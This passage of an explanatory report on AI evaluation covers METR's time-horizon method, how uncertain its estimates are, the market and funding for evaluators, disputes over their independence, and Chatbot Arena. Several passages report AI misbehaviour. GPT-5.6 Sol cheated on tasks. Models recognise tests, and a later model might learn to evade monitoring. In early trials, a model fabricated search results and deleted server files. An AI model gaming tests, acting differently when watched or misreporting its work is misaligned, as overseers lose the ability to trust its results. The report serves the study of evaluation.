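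Each rule depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. If it would have solved the task honestly, a fail is too harsh. Evaluators can avoid this guesswork by closing the loophole and running the task again. METR removed or rewrote some easily gamed tasks when it built version 1.1.

Models can also distort results by recognising that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, but gave no figure for how often. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognition matters more for a test of whether a model behaves well when it thinks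 nobody is checking than for a coding test, where a model usually has little reason to do worse.

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use and read the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects it is being tested. Both methods become less effective as models improve. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught something worse. It would worry more about a later model that seemed well behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a pre-release test can't establish whether it has, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

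### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for each task and a success rate for each model on it. It turns these into a horizon with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The slope b controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(b). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average b of roughly 0.6 for the models in the original study, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

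Suppose Larkfield's model Heron has h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer than 60 minutes, so log₂ h − log₂ t = −2, and p = 1/(1 + exp(1.2)) = 1/4.32, or about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. Heron's horizon is therefore an hour if the user needs 50% reliability and about 12 minutes if the user needs 80%.

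At 99% reliability, the same curve gives 18 seconds. That figure isn't trustworthy, because a few broken tasks could change it completely. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% of the tasks were unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

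METR chooses the h and b that make a model's actual results most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The method works only if longer tasks are harder for AI. When METR applied the method to other subjects, it excluded from the main analysis any benchmark on which more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25.

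The curve doesn't always fit the data. *How to game the METR plot* observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. Its failures on every task between two and four hours long pulled the whole curve down. The essay objects to drawing conclusions about individual models, or about the race between the United States and China, from just 14 samples.

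Very short tasks can also distort the curve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on every task under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the original curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. METR also tested several other curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results. Curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the separate slopes partly reflected noise.

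*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the time-horizon scale. Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. So a steady doubling time on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean steady progress by other measures.

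### How uncertain are the estimates?

METR estimates the error with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task in the same way. It then fits the curve again. It repeats this process many times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

| Model and scoring rule | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
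|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (January 2026 estimate) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (January 2026 estimate) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

After publishing the January figures, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. Even without that correction, the intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap so much that the table is poor evidence about which was better. A direct comparison on the same tasks would be more informative, because luck in the choice of tasks affects both models.

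METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in each direction, and the bootstrap accounts for it. The intervals don't account for errors in the human times or uncertainty about the shape of the curve. ErnestScribbler found that including random errors in the times would widen the intervals by 14%. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, but the results generally stayed within the published intervals. The scoring rule for cheating affected GPT-5.6 Sol's result more than either of these factors, and no interval in the table accounts for it.

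### Publishing, and replacing the test

METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. The chart therefore has gaps. As of August 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models.

The shortage of long tasks was a more serious problem. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR then added a notice to its chart that measurements above that length are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to set an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. The model passed some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR wrote that it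 would need more hard tasks to find a limit by testing alone.

Other groups have run into the same problem with smaller tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works without writing out its reasoning. The model nearly saturated the tasks, and the rough estimate of its time horizon was between eight minutes and an hour. Before Astra, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

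The obvious repair is to write harder tasks, but this changes the measurement. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and so show a slightly different trend. If a government had set a legal limit of four hours, GPT-5 would have been well under it on the first version (2.3 hours) and close to it on the second (3.6 hours), even though the model hadn't changed.

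Some long tasks take less work to build than others. In MirrorCode, which METR made with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The test checks the copy against the original program, so nobody has to write a solution. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can already complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. This approach helps only with work that is easy to check, which is the work agents already do best.

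METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, more than three times METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol five months earlier, though the interval around that estimate also reached 40 hours.

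The open-ended tasks need human graders, an expense that automatic checking had removed. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. So the finding that agents lag on judgement depends on human judges, who are slower than a program and may disagree with one another.

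Between these revisions, METR had to assess new models with the evidence available. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It used its own tests only as a supplement. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its main conclusion on one task and information from Anthropic. The task was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

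METR owned its test and controlled the scoring, but once models saturated the test, it had to rely more on the developer's figures, which weakens the case for outside measurement. An evaluator that wants to stay independent has to keep building new tasks before models saturate the old ones, and METR's last set took person-years of expert time.

### Composite indices and broad suites

An outside group can avoid some of this work by combining existing benchmarks into a composite index. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models' performance and price, publishes one called the Intelligence Index. Version 4, from January 2026, averaged ten benchmarks in four equally weighted groups (agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability). Version 5 replaced it in October.

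An index of this kind can cover many subjects and rank a new model within days. When models saturate one component, the index's owner can replace it and keep the rest. But the total has no natural unit. Suppose Heron scores 80 on coding and 40 on each of the other three groups, while a rival scores 50 on all four. With equal weights, both get 50. If coding counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Heron would get 56 and the rival would still get 50. Both choices of weights are reasonable, since a software company and a hospital care about different things. A 60-minute horizon can be wrong in all the ways described above, but it refers to the time people take, so there is a correct value to compare it with.

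Two academic test suites from 2022 tried to cover as much as possible. BIG-bench collected 204 tasks from about 450 contributors. Stanford's HELM tested 30 models in 16 core settings and measured accuracy along with qualities such as fairness, toxicity and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). That first round required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. Both suites' rankings of the best models are now mainly of historical interest.

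Anthropic described its troubles with BIG-bench and HELM in 2023. It stopped using BIG-bench because the benchmark took considerable engineering to install, ran too slowly to finish all 204 tasks in a reasonable time, and had bugs in some tasks. HELM's staff ran their own tests, which saved Anthropic the labour, but getting results could take months. HELM also gave every model the same style of prompt. This is supposed to make comparisons fair, but the prompts lacked the dialogue format that Anthropic had trained Claude to expect, which put Claude at a disadvantage and made its scores misleading.

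Even a single small benchmark was hard to run properly. One of Anthropic's best engineers spent a week implementing BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering. A model then got an apparently excellent bias score, close to zero, but staff read its answers and found that it was mostly failing to answer the questions.

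## Is there a market for AI evaluation?

In an ordinary market, buyers pay sellers and can go to another seller if they don't like the first. Some AI evaluation works like that, but safety testing of the most capable models resembles it least. METR, for example, doesn't charge developers for its tests and gives the results away.

AI evaluation includes three kinds of work, each with different buyers. Safety testing of frontier models is meant to find out whether a model such as Larkfield's Heron could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Performance comparison helps a company choose between Heron and a rival. Assurance checks a particular product, such as a bank's loan-screening tool built on Heron. Assurance is a market, and performance comparison is partly one. Frontier safety testing is closer to grant-funded science, although developers have begun to put large sums into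 it.

| | Frontier safety testing | Performance comparison | Assurance of deployed products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, governments and, increasingly, developers | Companies choosing a model, for private tests | Companies that sell or use the product |
| Who sells? | A few small specialist groups and, since September 2026, Accenture | Ranking companies, consultancies and contractors | Hundreds of firms in the UK alone |
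| Is there a price? | Often not | For private tests; public rankings are usually free to read | Yes |
| Who chooses the seller? | The developer under test | The customer | The customer |

### Assurance of deployed products

The best figures for assurance are British. A UK government survey from November 2024 estimated that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance goods and services, employed 12,572 people and generated about £1.01 billion. BCS's *What is AI assurance* specifies that this figure is gross value added, the value of what the firms produced minus what they bought in to produce it, so their revenue would be higher. About £360 million came from 84 firms that specialise in AI assurance.

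The average firm in the survey therefore has 24 employees. The average specialist adds about £4.3 million a year, roughly three times as much as the average non-specialist. The firms are small, but customers have plenty to choose from. A 2023 analysis found only 17 specialists, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

The British government wants this industry to grow, and its estimate relies on a broad definition, since most of the 524 firms also do other things. But a separate count suggests that a related industry is growing too. According to the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, the number of firms offering security services for AI rose from 66 in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 one. Some firms probably appear in both the assurance and the security figures.

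People pay for assurance to avoid losses. If a bank's lending tool wrongly rejects good borrowers, the bank loses their business and may face a lawsuit. The bank knows what it wants tested and has the loan files to test the tool on. It can also hire a different evaluator the next year.

The market is still immature. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that various factors limit both the supply of assurance and the demand for it in those sectors. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a related problem among companies that use AI. They have built impressive checks, largely from scratch, but have no shared standards or independent verification to show others that the checks work. Fathom is a nonprofit funded by philanthropy, and it refuses corporate donations. Without a standard, a buyer can compare two assurance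 firms' prices much more easily than their quality.

### Comparing models before choosing one

Anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale, so the market for performance comparison is easy to enter. Artificial Analysis ranks models publicly, and Scale AI sells evaluation services. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that many kinds of company, including the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Revenue figures are hard to find, partly because a contractor may sell a comparison as one piece of a larger job.

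Public rankings are harder to fund than private tests. Suppose a $50,000 test would show whether Heron or its rival fixes bugs better, and knowing the answer would save each of 200 companies $10,000. Together they would save $2 million, but no single company would spend $50,000 to save $10,000, and each would prefer to wait for someone else to publish the result. A bank that wants to know how Heron handles the bank's own loan files has to pay for the test itself, because nobody else will run it, and its competitors learn nothing from the result.

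A private comparison is an ordinary service sold for a price, while a public ranking is more like journalism and needs another source of funding. Developers often produce the comparisons themselves. Curi notes that some of today's evaluation methods, including coding benchmarks and maths tests, grew out of efforts to market new models.

This may affect which qualities get measured. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations omit how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses vary from one prompt to another. His firm has something to gain from saying so, but the complaint is plausible, since Larkfield has little reason to advertise how many security holes Heron writes into its customers' code.

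### Who tests frontier models for safety?

If Heron could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the people who most need to know are the patients, who may never buy anything from Larkfield. The 200 companies in the example could have split the cost of their test. Patients can't easily do that, which is the main reason donors and governments pay for so much of this work.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the most systematic picture of who does the testing. It links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. There were 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

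Different developers use the same few outside evaluators, some of which receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Funding for evaluators comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than if funders and evaluators were matched at random.

Suppose, for example, that ten evaluators each have three funders, drawn at random from a list of 30. Each funder then has a one in ten chance of backing any given evaluator, and on average backs one. The chance that at least one funder backs five or more evaluators is about 5%, so coincidence would be a poor explanation if it happened. The overlap could still have an innocent explanation, since few donors care about testing AI and a donor who knows one evaluator will soon hear of others. But if that donor lost interest, at least half of the evaluators would lose funding at the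 same time.

The mapping can only include ties that evaluators or funders disclose. If Larkfield pays an evaluator and neither discloses it, the evaluator will appear independent of Larkfield, so the mapping's count of evaluators funded by developers is a minimum. The mapping could overstate how concentrated funding is if it misses small donors, or understate it if one donor gives through two intermediaries and is counted as two sources.

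System cards are also a selective record, because developers write them. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers decide how to provide access to their models and which results to feature. If Larkfield left an embarrassing result out of Heron's card, it would not be among the 519. The 68% is a share of evaluations, so a multiple-choice test that runs in an afternoon counts as much as a three-month investigation.

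### How large is the field?

The specialists are few and small. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that METR tells the press it has about 35 employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that evaluate AI, has twelve members. If all twelve were as large as METR, they would employ 420 people, many of them doing other work. British assurance firms employ about 30 times that number. Brundage and colleagues list the rapid growth of audit providers, without a loss of quality, among the four most urgent challenges for frontier auditing.

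A new evaluator needs adequate resources as well as skilled staff. Adan and colleagues distinguish control of a test's design from control of its resources, and also ask whether those resources are adequate. They find evaluators in four positions. AfroBench, a test of African languages, depends on resources that its designers do not control. Lelapa AI designs and runs its own tests but lacks the means to expand them. In the joint exercises among government institutes, Kenya's institute contributed to tests that others ran, while the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

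Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. A well-funded new evaluator could buy computing power, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. The company being tested can therefore decide who enters the market.

### Is there a price?

Donations provide most of METR's income. Its listed supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), several foundations, pooled funds, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units of text that developers use to set charges for their models.

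METR's budget therefore looks much like a research institute's. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says to potential donors that each of METR's main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. According to its next progress report, donations had helped METR hire researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer by June. METR had also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a massive scale, for anyone to use, whereas a company that relied on fees would have had good reason to keep it private.

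Companies have since announced plans to invest much more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and testing their safeguards.

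Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year. That is 40 times what METR sought for one line of work and 20 times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. But the $1 billion is a planned investment, and neither company has given a price for an evaluation.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also Anthropic's customer, and the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be a better way to pay evaluators, but said it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

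Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists independence among the company's criteria for an evaluator, which means holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Neither Accenture nor METR meets this criterion perfectly. Accenture has a contract with Anthropic, though it has many other clients and could probably survive losing it. METR takes no cash from Anthropic but would find its work harder without the company's free tokens.

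### Who chooses the evaluator?

Frontier developers now have several outside evaluators to choose from. By October, Anthropic was working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the assessors were good choices but that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

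These are real choices, but the developer makes them. In an ordinary market, the people who rely on a service can usually take their business elsewhere. Here, patients at the hospital can't replace an evaluator they distrust, and METR's donors can withdraw their money but can't give another group access to Larkfield.

Laws have also begun to create buyers. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. This should give auditors steadier demand than voluntary commitments do, since Larkfield couldn't stop buying audits. But a compliance audit may involve little new testing of Heron, and Larkfield would still hire the auditor.

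### Do evaluators and developers know each other too well?

A field with a few hundred people and a handful of funders is bound to be close-knit. In September 2026, critics faulted METR in particular for such close ties. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. Critics also objected to ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on the dangers of AI.

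One of Curi's examples was METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another had recently left Anthropic to work at METR.

Gyges made the fullest case against METR, arguing that it could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It compares METR with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes the office as part of a coworking space in Berkeley, California, with various AI safety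 groups as neighbours.

Gyges also argues that 35 people are too few to watch a company with thousands of employees, that free tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment, and that Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked.

The argument about donors is less direct. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which was funded by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. A list of direct grants would show only RAND as the source of this money. Gyges writes that Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

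METR replied to some of this, telling Curi that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. On its website, METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

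The reply is convincing about cash and the timing of Christiano's appointment, but less so about friendships, a complaint METR had already conceded in its disclosure. The disclosure lets readers discount METR's conclusions, but they can't tell from it by how much.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the whole AI Evaluator Forum. It traces links among AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and the evaluators the charities support. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds have also supported METR.

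Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded, through a charity, the groups that judged oil companies. The essay gives no example of a tie that changed a finding. Its argument is about whether the public can be expected to trust the arrangement. Its test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

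People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have adequate access, computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and how they present results. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If that reading is right, someone who left Larkfield last month and has an offer to return could still count as independent when testing Heron.

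Stricter rules would shrink an already small field. If 400 people could do this work and 100 of them had left a frontier developer within the past two years, a two-year waiting period would exclude a quarter of the field, including those who know most about how developers currently work. The accounting profession can apply such a rule more easily because it is large.

The critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Those who worry that evaluators share effective altruism's outlook tend to expect them to exaggerate the dangers of AI, while those who worry about evaluators' friendships with developers expect them to be too lenient. Leicht adds that developers have used somewhat frightening results to their own advantage, as evidence of how capable their models are. An alarming report therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator was independent.

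Researchers in other grant-funded sciences are also close-knit, and they cope partly by letting outsiders repeat their experiments. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on a public model, but a second evaluator can't repeat a test on a model that Larkfield hasn't released unless Larkfield gives it access.

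## Does one group's measurement bring in competing evaluators?

Supporters of prototyping hope that one successful evaluator will lead others to start. This has clearly happened in at least one case, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. Several groups have copied its method, but the known copies cover specialised subjects, so they mostly don't compete with it directly. In safety testing of frontier models, the evidence mainly shows that some groups started after others, which doesn't establish that the earlier groups led the later ones to start.

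One group's measurement brings in a competitor only if a second evaluator starts, or starts sooner, because of the first. The two must also offer the same work to the same buyer. If one group tests Larkfield's model Heron for hacking ability and another tests whether it could help someone make a pathogen, Larkfield has two evaluators but can't replace either with the other.

### How a first test could help or hinder newcomers

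Suppose a nonprofit builds the first good test of whether an AI agent can break into a company's network, and runs it on Heron. Banks start asking for the results, and other groups see that there is demand. Two of the nonprofit's engineers leave to start their own group. A university team notices that the test leaves out attacks by email and builds one that includes them. A foundation that has never funded evaluation sees the publicity and looks for a similar group to support.

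The nonprofit can also make entry cheaper by sharing its work. If the test cost $2 million, including $1.2 million for software, releasing the software would let a second group start for $800,000. METR's Hawk and the British government's Inspect should both lower entry costs in this way. But if the nonprofit also publishes Heron's results for free, few banks will pay a second group for similar ones, and that group may never recover its $800,000. This is a problem for a firm but may not be for a university with a grant.

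Access is harder to share than software. Once Larkfield has spent months agreeing terms with one evaluator, it has little reason to repeat the process with an unknown group. A METR staff member argued in an online discussion that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity or expertise. If so, adding evaluators wouldn't necessarily increase the amount of testing.

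New evaluators also have to overcome customers' habits. If Larkfield has published the scores of three versions of Heron on a well-known test, customers will want the fourth version's score on the same test. A new test, even a better one, would have no earlier scores for comparison.

### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In early 2023, its members thought someone should be responsible for checking whether new models could cause a catastrophe, and they tried to take on that job. They knew of others evaluating models for dangerous properties, but most were working on quick, automatic benchmarks, whereas ARC Evals wanted researchers to spend months probing a model. The earlier work may have influenced the team's plans, mainly by showing what others were already doing.

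The team first asked whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To test this, the team connected the model to a small program that let the model run commands on a server and delegate subtasks to new copies of itself. In one trial, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to improve this program's code. The model searched a file, got a blank result, and wrote a summary of matches that didn't exist. It also tended to sabotage itself by deleting all the files on the server. The team thought that asking whether a language model could replicate itself would hardly have made sense a few years earlier, but more capable models had made the test worth building.

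ARC Evals also ran pilots on GPT-4 and Claude. According to METR's list of posts, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit called METR. This did not add an evaluator, since the same team continued in a new organisation. Later that month, METR offered outsiders a bounty for ideas, specifications and working code for hard tasks. Newcomers could then take part as METR's suppliers, which is easier than starting a rival.

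METR's early pilots would have been difficult for anyone to copy. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, they took place under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR didn't consider them audits. It said its top priority was developing the science of evaluation, and it wanted to build procedures that governments, developers or other outside groups could use. It also said it would be happy to see others enter the field.

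The same statement lists what would determine whether METR did more third-party testing itself. The factors include whether governments required developers to give access, whether developers were keen, whether METR could hire the right people, and how well governments and other evaluators carried out the tests. If those other groups did well, METR would presumably have less reason to expand its own testing.

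METR's clearest influence has been on developers. METR reports that it prototyped an approach in which developers plan stronger safeguards as their models' measured abilities increase, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Larkfield can't follow such a policy without measuring what Heron can do, which creates work for evaluators. But Larkfield may do this work itself, as developers do for most of the evaluations in their system cards.

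Success has also brought METR money. It announced funding from The Audacious Project in October 2024, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Donors may then look for similar groups to fund, or they may conclude that METR's work is enough.

### From Chatbot Arena to a company

In *Chatbot Arena*, the project's founders Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) named three earlier tests they wanted to improve on: Stanford's HELM, lm-evaluation-harness, and OpenAI's evals project. They thought the first two worked for common academic tasks but not for open-ended questions. OpenAI's project collected better questions but had no way to rank all the participating models.

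The flaws in a first test can lead others to build an alternative, and this mechanism is unusually well documented. Anthropic was dissatisfied with HELM too.

But the founders also had their own reason to build the arena. They belonged to LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities that had recently released a chatbot called Vicuna. They had used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna's answers, but this method could not easily rank each new model as it arrived. Vicuna came first of the nine models on the arena's first leaderboard. The arena didn't begin as a fully outside evaluator, because its makers were ranking their own model against other people's, though hiding the models' names from voters made this less of a problem.

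The arena used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Vicuna was rated 1169 and Meta's LLaMA 932, a difference of 237 points, so Vicuna should win about 80% of their contests. After each vote, A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where R_A is the old rating, S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_A is the expected score, and K sets how quickly ratings move. With K = 4, a win would raise LLaMA's rating by about 3.2 points and Vicuna's by about 0.8.

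The method can rank a new model after relatively few votes, without matching it against every other model. It is also easy for others to copy. The founders released their calculations and voting data but withheld the conversations because of concerns about privacy and toxicity.

Copying the audience is harder. Suppose voters prefer Heron to a rival 52% of the time. With 100 direct votes, the standard error of the observed share is about 5 percentage points, so the result gives almost no evidence about which is better. With 2,500 votes, the standard error is 1 point, just small enough to detect the difference. A new site that gets 50 votes a week on this pair would need 50 weeks to collect that many, and both companies might have replaced their models by then.

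The arena had 4,700 votes in its first week. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 and described the platform as one of the most referenced leaderboards, widely cited by leading developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported over 3 million. By the middle of 2026, the company, now called Arena, had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users (Arena, 2026). That many votes and users must make it hard for a general-purpose rival to start from nothing.

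In September 2024, LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said that the project had outgrown its parent and needed more independence and long-term growth. The founders then formed a company to get more resources and promised to remain neutral, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). A month later, LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding. It planned to keep the leaderboard open and offer developers tools for tracking performance and feedback on their models.

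This is one way to fund public rankings. The public gets the ranking for free, and the votes also produce something that customers will buy. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, so potential competitors now know that customers will pay.

### Who copied the arena?

Later platforms openly took up the idea. *DSArena* (2026) credits Chatbot Arena with pioneering blind votes between pairs of models, and describes two successors. Copilot Arena asks programmers to choose between code suggestions inside the software they use to write code. SciArena asks people to vote on long responses that use published research to answer scientific questions.

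DSArena applies the method to data science. Its models process data, build a predictive model and produce a complete report, which may be a slide presentation. Voters give reasons for their choices, and the researchers compare the votes with measurable features of the reports and of how the models did the work. In the original arena, people only chose the answer they preferred.

These citations are good evidence that the method spread from the first arena, but weaker evidence that the later platforms wouldn't have existed without it, since asking people to choose between two options is an old idea. Zheng and colleagues noted that Anthropic had already used Elo ratings for language models. Someone who wants to know whether Heron writes good data reports would probably consult DSArena in addition to the general arena.

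Artificial Analysis is closer to being a rival, because a company choosing a model could read either ranking and skip the other. Its Intelligence Index averages existing benchmarks, so it too depends on what earlier test-makers built, but that doesn't show that their success prompted Artificial Analysis to start. Another evaluator might compete with the toolmaker Transluce for a grant and also use its tools.

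Existing evaluators can also enter new areas. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Arena has expanded from measuring people's preferences to measuring factual accuracy and how well agents carry out tasks. In October 2026, it released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI can deviate from human values in real use. This brings Arena closer to the subjects METR studies, and suggests that some of the competition in safety measurement may come from a company that made its money from other kinds of measurement.

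### Can a developer pay for more evaluators?

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to fund outside groups to develop evaluations, saying that demand was outpacing supply. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) linked the offer to growing criticism of existing benchmarks. By then, HELM was about two years old, and ARC Evals and the arena had been operating for over a year. If their success was attracting new evaluators, it wasn't attracting enough to meet Anthropic's demand.

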